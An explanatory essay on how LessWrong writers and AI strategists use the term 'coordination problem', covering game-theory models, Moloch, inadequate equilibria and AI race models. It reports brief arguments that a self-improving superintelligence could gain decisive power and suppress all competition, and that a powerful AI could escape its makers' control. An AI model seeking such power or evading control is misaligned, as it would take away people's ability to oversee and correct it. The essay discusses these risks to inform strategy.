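# How LessWrong and AI strategists use the term "coordination problem"

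## What LessWrong means by a coordination problem

Writers on the web forum LessWrong use "coordination problem" to mean a situation in which the members of a group would do better by acting jointly but act separately and miss the better outcome. LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about human rationality and has become one of the main places where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The phrase is common there and in the wider debate on AI strategy, where people often use it to explain why companies and governments keep racing to build systems that many of their own leaders call dangerous. Economists and game theorists use the term more narrowly, and the difference affects what one should do about the problem.

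LessWrong's page for the tag *Coordination / Cooperation* defines coordination as the problem of getting separate people or groups to decide together what each will do, so that the result is good. It gives driving on the same side of the road as an easy example and moving everyone to a better social network as a hard one. Most of a network's value comes from the people already on it, so nobody wants to be the only one to leave. The page describes cooperation as a closely related idea, which it defines as acting for the collective good despite the temptation of a short-term gain at other people's expense. It adds that many failures of civilization are failures of coordination, and that failures to coordinate or cooperate are likely causes of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) such as AI and nuclear war.

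LessWrong's editors assert all this in a few lines and leave the arguments to the posts, whose subjects range from the ethics of reclining airplane seats to an open letter for an international AI treaty. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions whether AI belongs among the hard cases. Grace starts from the common wisdom that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard, and asks exactly what makes it hard.

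### One table, two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose Ann and Bob must each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

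Ann and Bob are in a prisoner's dilemma. Ann gains by defecting whatever Bob does, because she gets 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Bob's position is the same. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, but joint cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone goes from 2 to 3. Moving from joint defection to joint cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Both players would welcome it, but neither has a reason to cooperate first or to keep cooperating once both do.

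Now fine a lone defector 2. The 3s in the table become 1s and nothing else changes. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so she wants to cooperate too. If he defects, she still wants to defect. The game has become a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, and it has two Nash equilibria, one better for both players than the other. Ann should cooperate if she thinks the chance that Bob will do so is above one half. (A fine of 2 on every defector, including two who defect together, would go further. Joint defection would pay −1 each, cooperating would be best whatever the other did, and the problem would be gone.)

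The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a deer together, though any of them may run off after a passing hare. Brian Skyrms's lecture *The Stag Hunt* (2001) distinguishes the game from the prisoner's dilemma, in which individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit. In a stag hunt, mutual benefit conflicts with personal risk, and what a rational player does depends on what they believe about the other player.

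Skyrms showed that repeating the game can have the same effect as the fine, without an outsider to collect it. Suppose that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, and that a player can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. With the payoffs in the table, two conditional cooperators expect 5 each in total. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator expects 4.5, and the cooperator expects 1.5. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. This is again a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's strategy. Repetition therefore leaves the players with a problem of trust, which is easier than the problem they started with.

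When a game has several equilibria, players who cannot communicate need a way to choose the same one. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people pick without communicating because each expects the others to pick it.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

The economist Jean-Robert Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* uses these same payoffs and distinguishes between the two games. A coordination problem in his narrow sense has several stable outcomes, and the players have to settle on the same one. Coordination failure happens when they settle on a worse one, from which no individual can move the group. It results from uncertainty about what others will do, without any conflict of interest. A bank run is an example, because each person does best by doing what most others do, whether that is leaving savings in the bank or withdrawing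 them. Tyran treats the prisoner's dilemma as a cooperation problem, "related to but distinct from" this, because it has a single, inefficient equilibrium and a self-interested player defects no matter what anyone expects. He notes that economists dispute how much the theory explains outside the laboratory, since it is difficult to test in the field.

LessWrong's tag covers both games. This broad sense has some merit because the two situations feel alike to the people in them, who can all see a better outcome but don't move toward it. Which game they are in also depends on the rules, as the fine and the repeated game show, and the LessWrong writer Abram Demski has argued that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts. A single term makes it easy to connect such cases with one another and with related ideas like Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that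 makes everyone give up something they all value.

The broad sense of the term obscures whether a promise to cooperate would solve the problem. In the stag hunt it would, because once Ann is convinced that Bob will cooperate, she wants to cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, being convinced of this only shows her that she can get 3 by defecting. Calling a situation a coordination problem therefore leaves open whether the people involved only need to talk to each other or need someone to enforce cooperation.

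Some writers use the term even more broadly. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* (johnswentworth, 2019) includes cases where the obstacle is that nobody involved knows what is possible, rather than the payoffs or a lack of trust between the players. For example, a biologist and an econometrician may not know that their fields complement each other. A third party has to look for the opportunity, but connecting the two is then comparatively easy.

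### Snyder's five obstacles

In *A taxonomy of coordination problems* (2021), Damien Snyder calls something a coordination problem if a coordinated group would probably create a good solution but an individual, without coordination, is unlikely to take steps toward it. Getting people vaccinated doesn't qualify, because vaccination benefits most people regardless of what others do. Snyder identifies five kinds of obstacle within the category.

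People may fail to coordinate because they cannot communicate. Friends who want to meet at a restaurant but cannot message each other need a phone or, failing that, a Schelling point, such as their usual place at seven. If only one of them can send messages, that friend should dictate the plan, even if a better one exists.

Theft and other prisoner's dilemmas and tragedies of the commons are different, because each person gains by acting to the detriment of the group. The remedy is to punish defection enough that it no longer benefits the defector. Reputation does this with little effort in a small community, but nobody can remember the reputations of a million people in a city, so governments punish defectors there.

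In a stag hunt, the hard part is getting enough people to commit at the start, because the good outcome sustains itself past some threshold. Snyder recommends assurance contracts (pledges that bind only once enough others have made them), a fixed time for everyone to switch, and visible commitment, such as a hunter throwing away the rabbit gear. Snyder would even let organizers lie about how confident they are, which seems like poor advice because people may not trust them the next time.

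People are sometimes punished for trying to coordinate. Those who think bullying is mean keep quiet if saying so looks uncool, and citizens who want to remove a regime risk jail by telling each other. An anonymous poll can reveal a silent majority. A fearless advocate can make it safer for others to speak, and several accusers who come forward together, as in the MeToo movement, can force others to address accusations that would ruin any one of them who spoke alone.

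The remaining obstacle is disagreement about which good outcome to choose. Everyone wants a single party, but some want it at Alex's house and others at Beth's. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. People can settle it by talking it over, taking turns, voting, or letting an impartial judge decide. A political primary similarly helps voters settle on one candidate when they would otherwise split their vote among several similar ones.

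By the economists' test, only theft and its relatives fall outside the narrow sense of "coordination problem". The other four obstacles arise in games with more than one stable outcome. Snyder observes that a leader who directs everyone can deal with most of the five obstacles, and describes this as sidestepping coordination. A commenter reasonably replied that having a leader is one way people coordinate.

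While collecting examples, Snyder realized that many apparent coordination problems were really problems of other types: people were wrong, the result was not worth the effort, no one cared, or the group would have been better off splitting. Snyder resolved to say "stag hunt problem" or "tragedy of the commons problem" from then on, and half wanted a version of the post about "tabooing" the phrase, which on LessWrong means forbidding yourself a word so that you have to say what you mean by it.

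### Why the default is rabbit

The threshold in a stag hunt can be so hard to reach that sensible people do not try. Raemon (2019) argues this in *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"*, using figures from Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer. Five hunters share whatever they catch. Hunting stag takes 5 points of time and effort from each hunter, and a stag is worth 50, so a successful hunt leaves each of them 5 points ahead. Hunting rabbit takes 1 point, brings in 3 and needs no help. But if one hunter quietly goes after a rabbit, the stag escapes, and the other four have each used 5 points for a share of the rabbit worth 0.6.

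A hunter who started with 15 points can absorb that loss. Elliott, who started with 5, ends with 0.6, which is not enough for even the next rabbit hunt. If Elliott had been the one to hunt rabbit, 4.6 points would have remained. Dallas, with 6 points, can survive one failure and so has good reason to wait until the plan looks certain, even though none of the hunters dislikes stag.

Coordination is harder in larger groups. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier stag hunt, but a hunter who chooses stag gets 2 only if all ten others turn up, while one who chooses rabbit always gets 1. If each of the ten is 90% reliable, independently, the chance that all of them turn up is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Stag is then worth 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, so rabbit is the better choice. With only six others, stag would be worth 1.06, slightly more than rabbit. With ten, each would have to be more than 93% reliable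 for stag to be better. Even 90% is probably too high an estimate, because each of the ten is making the same calculation about everyone else.

Raemon's title means that, without special preparation, each hunter expects the others to choose rabbit. The observation is at least as old as Hume, who wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Skyrms quotes him and cites laboratory experiments that support him. Skyrms also describes models in which players meet at random, adopt whichever strategy has been working best and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the players spend almost all their time hunting hare. Stag hunting has better prospects if players can learn whom to hunt with, because stag hunters then find each other and prosper, and the rest may come to imitate them.

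Raemon advises people to choose rabbit in general, to keep about 30% of their resources in reserve, and to build common knowledge before proposing a stag hunt, so that everyone knows the plan is worthwhile and knows that the others know it. Raemon also wants people to stop saying "defect" when they mean "rabbit". A tenant who promises to pay the rent and then doesn't has defected. A colleague who nodded vaguely at somebody's big project and put in one hour, when the organizer had counted on ten, has chosen rabbit. The angry organizer has mistaken the nod for an agreement.

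### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract addresses the hunters' fear. LessWrong's *Assurance Contracts* page gives the example of a promise to join a protest if 100,000 people make the same promise. The promise has no effect if fewer people sign. In the hunt with ten others, signing carries no risk. If anyone refuses, everybody hunts rabbit and gets 1, and if all eleven sign, each gets 2. The signatories have a reason to keep their word, since each gets more from stag than from rabbit when everyone else hunts stag. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, once the pledge takes effect, each signatory can get 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it, so the contract needs a court or some other penalty to enforce it.

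The tag page links to a sequence of posts called *Kickstarter for Coordinated Action*. Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site on which a project collects its pledges only if they reach a target, and the sequence explores whether something similar could organize other kinds of joint action. The idea comes from a passage in Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, in which a visitor from another society is surprised that people here have the key concept and use it mainly for making video games. The visitor says that a majority of people must trust the institution that names the action, and must know that others trust it too. A new pledge platform therefore faces a stag hunt itself. According to LessWrong's page on the subject, people on the site generally agree that the existing tools are not good enough yet.

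One variant, the dominant assurance contract, pays signatories a bonus if the threshold is missed, which gives people a reason to sign even when they expect failure. In *Dominant Assurance Contract Experiment 2*, Arjun Panickssery reports trying it on blog readers, who were asked to send $20 each. If at least ten did, Panickssery would review a book on style by Steven Pinker; otherwise, everyone who paid would get $25 back. Nine people paid, so Panickssery lost $45. One small trial proves little about the method, but it shows that the person offering the contract takes on the risk that signatories avoid.

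### When the label does not fit

All these remedies depend on people wanting the outcome. Elizabeth, another LessWrong writer, describes a workplace where colleagues spoke warmly of "memo meetings", in which the organizer writes down the main points beforehand and everyone starts by reading and commenting on them. But the meetings kept not happening, or went badly. Elizabeth thought this was a coordination problem until a boss remarked that no one else liked reading and writing that much. Elizabeth concluded that the colleagues would rather have inefficient meetings than do the work of making them efficient, and that nobody argued for this because it sounded bad. No Pareto improvement was available, so better organizing could not have helped.

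In a thread on *Divia's Shortform*, a page of brief LessWrong posts, someone replying to Divia raised a related worry that the framing implies coordination is the only problem. They added that participants often expect something other than an equal share of the proceeds, in which case their interests differ too.

A LessWrong commenter raised a sharper objection to Raemon, who had been writing about coordinating with tens, hundreds or thousands of people. In the commenter's World A, hunting stag accomplishes nothing unless everyone does it. In World B, *n* stag hunters bring home *n*¹·¹ stags, so ten hunters get about 12.6, and if one stays away the other nine still get about 11.2. Better coordination is welcome in World B but rarely worth much sacrifice, and it matters more that each hunter tries to get the theory of hunting right than that they all use the same theory. The commenter thought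 World B was more common and distrusted people who assumed World A without arguing for it, because "it's a coordination problem" would make "an awfully convenient excuse" for choices made for other reasons.

Raemon conceded much of this, replying that stag and rabbit were a simplification and that norms are not all-or-nothing. Problems arise when groups push different norms in the same space and people annoy or confuse one another. The commenter answered that this was closer to a battle of the sexes, and Raemon agreed that this might be the better formulation. It fits the main example in Raemon's post well. Raemon wanted the office's Friday philosophy discussions to stop meandering and pointedly took out a laptop when they didn't, but later learned that a colleague needed the meandering to think. Raemon still stood by the advice to check whether people who seem to be defecting can be brought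 to coordinate on your plan. If they are not making some basic mistake, you may have to persuade them that the plan is good or learn from them what is wrong with it.

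## Moloch, multipolar traps and inadequate equilibria

Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and in *Howl*, Allen Ginsberg blames him for the prisons, smokestacks and asylums of modern life. Alexander (2014) borrowed the name in *Meditations on Moloch* to explain how a society can keep doing things that everyone in it hates. Each person responds sensibly to incentives that everyone else's behavior creates. He describes this as a demon's work because that makes it easier to notice that no one is in charge. The name has spread beyond his blog. For example, Batu El and James Zou titled their 2025 paper on language models that compete for audiences "Moloch's Bargain" (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

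Alexander uses "Moloch" for the competition in multipolar traps, where many competitors share a value and those who sacrifice it outcompete those who refuse. The term "inadequate equilibrium" comes from LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and means a stable social arrangement that fails at an achievable goal and that no one inside it can profitably fix. Competition is only one of the things that can keep such an arrangement in place.

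### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a piece he had written about five years earlier and no longer fully agreed with. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste reduces every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700 a month.

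A farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and start to disconnect their filters.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer gains $299 by disconnecting his filter, however many others have already done so. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Each disconnection costs the other farms a total of $999. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone used a filter, but any of them would still lose $299 by reconnecting alone.

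Steve now proposes a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact unravels as the others copy him. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who doesn't filter. Alexander chose a lake because dividing it into private parcels wouldn't stop waste from drifting across the boundaries. His real-world example is the northern cod fishery off Canada, which he says collapsed because no one wanted to fish less and leave the catch to competitors.

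An assurance contract would, in theory, stop Mike from free riding. If no filter runs until all thousand farmers sign, he has to choose between $700 and nothing. But one stubborn or confused farmer can block the contract, and with a lower threshold every farmer would prefer to be among those who don't sign. Someone would also have to inspect the filters after the signing, because a farmer who disconnects his filter still gains $299.

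### Why Alexander expects the traps to get worse

In the general form of the trap, competitors all want more of one thing, such as profit. One of them discovers a way to get more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but they are all worse off because the value is gone. The process then repeats with another value.

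Alexander's purest case is an island of rats who spend their days eating and making art. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, those who give up art to look for food survive a little more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art. A sect of rats that limited itself to two offspring per couple would disappear in the same way. His list also includes sweatshops, military spending and governments that cut taxes to compete for businesses. He adds some milder cases, in which competition doesn't reduce anyone to subsistence but still prevents improvement. For example, scientists might all prefer better statistical methods, but anyone who adopts them first will get less striking results.

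If traps are this common, life should be much worse than it is. Alexander thinks four things limit the damage. A surplus of resources lets people spend time on art and kindness without losing out to those who don't. Physical limits also help. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work from them, and even in the most zealous sect, a mother can have only one baby every nine months. Some competitions reward serving people, since companies have to attract customers and workers, and politicians have to attract voters. Finally, people coordinate, which for Alexander means making agreements and having some way to enforce them. Police can enforce agreements, but so can students who shun a classmate for cheating.

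Alexander expects technology to undermine all four. Robots don't need food or sleep. Minds that could copy themselves might multiply until they had used up any surplus. A company whose robots outperform every human has no reason to employ people, and people without wages can't buy much. The internet helps people organize, but coordination works only if the people coordinating hold most of the force and enforcement is possible. He worries about untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling things, which could make enforcement impossible. He also thinks that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would hold most of the power more or less by definition, so coordinating against it would be useless.

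A country could ban dangerous research and try to isolate itself, but it would still have to compete with countries that hadn't. Alexander concludes that the only lasting escape is a "Gardener" over the entire universe, and that only a superintelligence that shares human values could fill that role. He thinks an AI that could improve itself fast enough might get so far ahead of everyone else that it could suppress competition permanently. If it had other values, it would destroy everything people care about, which he calls the ultimate trap.

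Alexander supports this with vivid examples, but he doesn't measure how often or how quickly competition destroys the values at stake. His passage on monarchy shows how hard it is to find anyone free of competitive pressure. He describes a monarch as someone who has already won every competition and can therefore ignore its incentives, though he grants that the monarch might be someone like Stalin. Readers replied that a monarch has to keep generals and officials loyal to stay in power, and so is competing like everyone else.

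### Yudkowsky's three causes

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is less apocalyptic and covers more kinds of failure. In the chapter "Moloch's Toolbox" he sorts the causes into three groups, a division he calls somewhat arbitrary: decision-makers would gain little by doing what helps others, they can't reliably learn what somebody else knows, or a group is in a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another one.

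His simplest example of a bad equilibrium is the classified-ads site Craigslist, where buyers and sellers had no way to rate one another. Everyone would be better off on a rival site, Danslist, that had ratings, but the first buyer or seller to switch would find no one to trade with. If, for example, trading is worth 2 to each side on Craigslist and 3 on Danslist, and being on a site without the other side is worth nothing, a seller who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. A seller should therefore switch only if the chance that the buyers will switch too is above 40%.

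This is a coordination problem in the narrow sense, because either site is a stable outcome once everyone uses it. Unlike the fish farmers, buyers and sellers don't need a king, since nobody wants to go back after everyone has moved to the better site. But they have to arrive at about the same time, which Craigslist managed at the start by concentrating on one city, San Francisco.

Yudkowsky thinks academic publishing is stuck for similar reasons. Scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees look there, and the committees look there because the best work is there. The publishers can therefore charge a great deal. In a few cases a journal's whole editorial board has resigned and started a new journal, and the field has followed. Some improvements may not need many people to switch at once. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested that scientists could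 praise colleagues whose methods are a little stricter than average and criticize those whose methods are laxer, which would raise standards gradually.

Yudkowsky's other two causes are not coordination problems in the narrow sense. Take infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors run into large veins. By his figures these infections once killed 60,000 patients a year in the United States, and enforcing a five-item checklist, with items like washing your hands, cut them by half or more. But hospitals generally didn't publish how their patients fared, and patients chose whichever nearby hospital took their insurance, so no hospital had a financial reason to enforce the checklist. Hospital managers were not waiting for one another to move. They just didn't benefit. (Hospitals did eventually start to adopt such precautions, and infections fell by 43% nationwide, so an inadequate equilibrium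 need not last forever.)

The standard example of asymmetric information is a used car. The owner knows that it is sound and worth $10,000. A buyer who fears a hidden defect will offer only $8,000, so the owner may keep it. As honest sellers leave the market, the remaining cars get worse on average and offers fall further. Buyer and seller both want to trade at a fair price, but the buyer needs to know the car's condition. Neither needs to know what anyone else will do. Yudkowsky thinks a similar difficulty explains why few people heard that an intravenous formula made with soybean oil was harming babies. Those who knew could not make their alarm more credible than everyone else's.

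Getting everyone to move at once would therefore help Craigslist users but not the hospital patients or the car buyer. Publishing death rates might help the patients, and a warranty might help the buyer.

Yudkowsky uses "coordination problem" in the broad sense. In the chapter's dialogue, an economist applies the term to the prisoner's dilemma, and also to occupational licensing because it involves regulatory capture (an industry's control over its own regulators) and the tragedy of the commons. But she reserves "inadequate" for cases where a better stable state exists and people haven't reached it. The lake without a king is therefore not an inadequate equilibrium, because pollution is its only stable outcome. It would become one if the farmers could set up a lasting authority but didn't.

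### Which cases fall under which idea

The lake is a multipolar trap either way, since competition pushes each farmer to give up clean water. Craigslist isn't one, because although its users are stuck, no one gets ahead by sacrificing anything. The rats are in a multipolar trap but hardly in an inadequate equilibrium, because they have no institutions that could have done better.

Some of Alexander's examples don't fit his general form. In one, everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects, or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates this, but nobody gains an advantage over anyone else by taking the shocks. They comply because they expect the others to enforce the rules, and if they all stopped together, they could stay stopped. This is a coordination problem in the narrow sense, with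 a particularly bad equilibrium.

*The Non-Libertarian FAQ* also has an example in which people fail to act together even though they aren't competing. Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay $100 a year, and it earns an extra $10 million a year from a practice that horrifies all of them. The only rival charges $150. If 100,000 customers left, the company would lose as much as it gains from the practice. But each customer who leaves pays $50 more a year, which is wasted if too few others leave and unnecessary if enough do. This is a free-rider problem, and the term "Moloch" fits it poorly.

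### How selfish do the farmers have to be?

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay on the blog Nintil, replies that Alexander is too pessimistic. It argues that he seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that lowering this to 95% would be about enough for niceness to win.

The price of a filter determines whether it would be enough on the lake. Suppose 95% selfish means that each farmer values a dollar for a neighbor at five cents. Running a filter saves the farmer $1 and saves the other 999 farms $999, which the farmer values at about $50. The total benefit of about $51 is less than the filter's $300 price, so the lake stays dirty. The farmers would have to value a neighbor's dollar at about 30 cents before they ran filters voluntarily. If a filter cost $50, valuing it at five cents would be enough.

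A little unselfishness therefore helps a lot when the sacrifice is small and many people benefit, but it helps less when competition drives out unselfish people. A farmer who keeps filtering while more than 700 others pollute loses money every month and will eventually have to sell, perhaps to someone less scrupulous.

### Demski: the game is usually repeated

Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, raises a deeper objection that does not depend on anyone being nice. Demski observes that people in apparent prisoner's dilemmas usually meet again. Repeated play, like Skyrms's conditional cooperators, makes the game resemble a stag hunt, in which cooperation can last.

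But there are many ways to cooperate, and they favor different people. Demski's players, Alice and Bob, have the same payoffs as Ann and Bob in their prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Bob always cooperates and Alice does so two thirds of the time. Each gets 2 when both cooperate, but when Alice defects she gets 3 and Bob gets nothing, so Alice averages 2⅓ per round and Bob 1⅓. Alice can hold Bob to this with a "grim trigger", a threat to defect forever if he ever stops cooperating. Bob may resent the deal, but he would get only 1 per round if they both defected.

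Bob could make the same threat in reverse, and there are endless deals in between. With these payoffs, both players do better than under joint defection as long as each cooperates more than half as often as the other. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any such pattern. This is an instance of the folk theorem, a result in game theory that almost any outcome of a repeated game can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could secure on their own.

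An unfair deal takes more patience to sustain than a fair one. Breaking either kind gains a player 1 in the current round. If there is always a 60% chance of another round, players can expect 1.5 more rounds. Equal cooperation gives Bob 1 more per round than joint defection, so by cheating he would lose an expected 1.5 in later rounds. That is more than he would gain, so he cooperates. Alice's deal gives him only ⅓ more per round than joint defection (assuming she decides when to defect by rolling a die they can both see). He would lose only 0.5 by cheating, so he cheats. With an 80% chance of another round, he can expect four more rounds and would lose 1⅓ by cheating, so he keeps to the deal.

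Now suppose Alice insists on her deal and Bob on its mirror image, each with a grim trigger. Both carry out their threats and get 1 each forever, although either deal would have been better for both. This is like the battle of the sexes, which Demski retells as two friends who want to meet but prefer different pubs. Demski concludes that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems". When people can agree on a solution, social norms or a government can generally enforce it. The hard part is agreeing, which gets harder as the number of parties grows.

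Demski sees no easy way to bargain, because people who accept any improvement on the status quo will end up with some poor deals, while those who refuse anything less than a perfectly fair deal may end up with none. Demski favors a middle course in which people hold to a standard of fairness but respond to an offer that falls short of it by cooperating less instead of walking away. If two people do this and their standards conflict, they will lose some of the possible gains, but they will lose less the closer their standards are.

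Repetition could in principle solve the fish farmers' problem. Suppose they all filter until someone stops, and then they all stop for good. A defector gains $299 once and gives up $700 in every later month, so even a one-in-three chance of another month would be enough to keep everyone filtering. But one broken filter, or one defector like Mike, would then ruin the lake forever. A milder punishment that fell only on the polluter would be safer, but the farmers would need to find out who was polluting and agree on a penalty, which is most of what Steve's kingdom was meant to provide.

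One reviewer on LessWrong objected that people die, so no human game can go on forever. The reviewer argued that if players know the maximum number of rounds, they will defect in the last possible one, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the start. Vanessa Kosoy answered that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite but unknown. She added that slightly erratic players can still end up cooperating even in a very long game of known length. The reviewer accepted the correction, which applies to most real interactions because people rarely know which one will be their last.

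Another reviewer tested Demski's claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma, and scored it four out of five. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War arms race all looked like bargaining over which deal to make. At the Glasgow climate talks, for example, an amendment on coal shifted effort from some countries to others. Doping in sport was less clear, and the reviewer considered giving it half a point before giving it a full one. An individual athlete faces a prisoner's dilemma with an authority that punishes defectors, but settling that authority's rules, such as when to allow a medical exemption, involves bargaining.

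The exception was marketing. Two rivals in a market of fixed size would both save money if neither advertised, but the law generally forbids companies to collude, so they can't negotiate an agreement to stop. This shows how much Demski's argument depends on the players being able to talk. Five textbook examples and one person's judgment are also weak evidence for a claim about "most" prisoner's dilemmas.

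It also depends on the players still being there for the next round. That is a fair assumption for governments and large companies, which deal with the same few rivals for decades, but a poor one for Alexander's harshest traps. The rats who keep making art die out before they can punish anyone, and a garment maker who won't run a sweatshop may go bankrupt while new competitors continue to enter the market.

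## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Competitors in the AI race may sacrifice safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) was the first paper to model this formally. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

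A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by cutting safety when µ is small.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity and µ are both 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. These effects balance when both teams choose a safety level of ½, which is a Nash equilibrium. Each team then has the same even chance of winning as it would if both were fully safe, but half of all victories end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is ¼ instead of ½.

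More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have no reason to do either, so they are always the safest. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team figures to 0%, 19% and 23%. Adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3%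 to about 1.3%.

### Is it an arms race?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) was an early challenge to the idea that AI developers are in an arms race. In Grace's version of an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes 10 from them. Building is better whatever the other player does. But if building anything meant everyone lost 10, nobody would want to build.

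Grace then supposes that building brings a 50% chance of doom. A player who builds alone expects −1, which is worse than the 0 each gets if neither builds. But if the other player builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. With the same payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45%, and building is never worthwhile if it is above 90%.

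Grace also tried a model in which half of a player's safety work benefits the rival. In one example, the best choice was to put everything into safety, even when the rival put everything into racing and unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. This was because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Grace thinks these models "probably aren't very good" but are better than the intuitions behind racing.

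AI companies' haste doesn't show which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to chess champions at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are certainly playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because chess can't win them a prize.

### How the chance of disaster changes the game

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two companies can each race or pace. In 2026, "pace" came to mean deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. If both pace, each gets 2. If only one races and there is no disaster, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.5. If both race and there is no disaster, each gets 1.5. If there is a disaster, both get 0. The table shows a company's expected payoffs.

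| Chance of disaster with one racer / two racers | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 2 | 2.7 | 0.45 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% / 60% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |
| 40% / 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Pacing is always best |

If its rival paces, a company does better by racing only if a single racer brings less than a one-in-three chance of disaster. If its rival races, the total danger matters less than how much a second racer adds to it. The company should then pace only if joining the race would cut the chance of avoiding disaster by more than two thirds. An increase in the risk of disaster from 40% to 60% falls short of that threshold, but an increase from 40% to 90% exceeds it.

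In the stag hunt, a company should pace if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will.

### The case for a stag hunt

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to end up at America's mercy has a reason to attack the data centers before the project is finished. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country. Each government would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to.

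In their game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, assuming their table lists the column player's payoff first, as their argument requires. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They add that the argument works even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The game would still be a stag hunt, but if mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a state would have to be over 90% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

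They also describe how a state that cares about survival could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it had a way of checking on China that brought the 20% below 10%, it would choose not to build.

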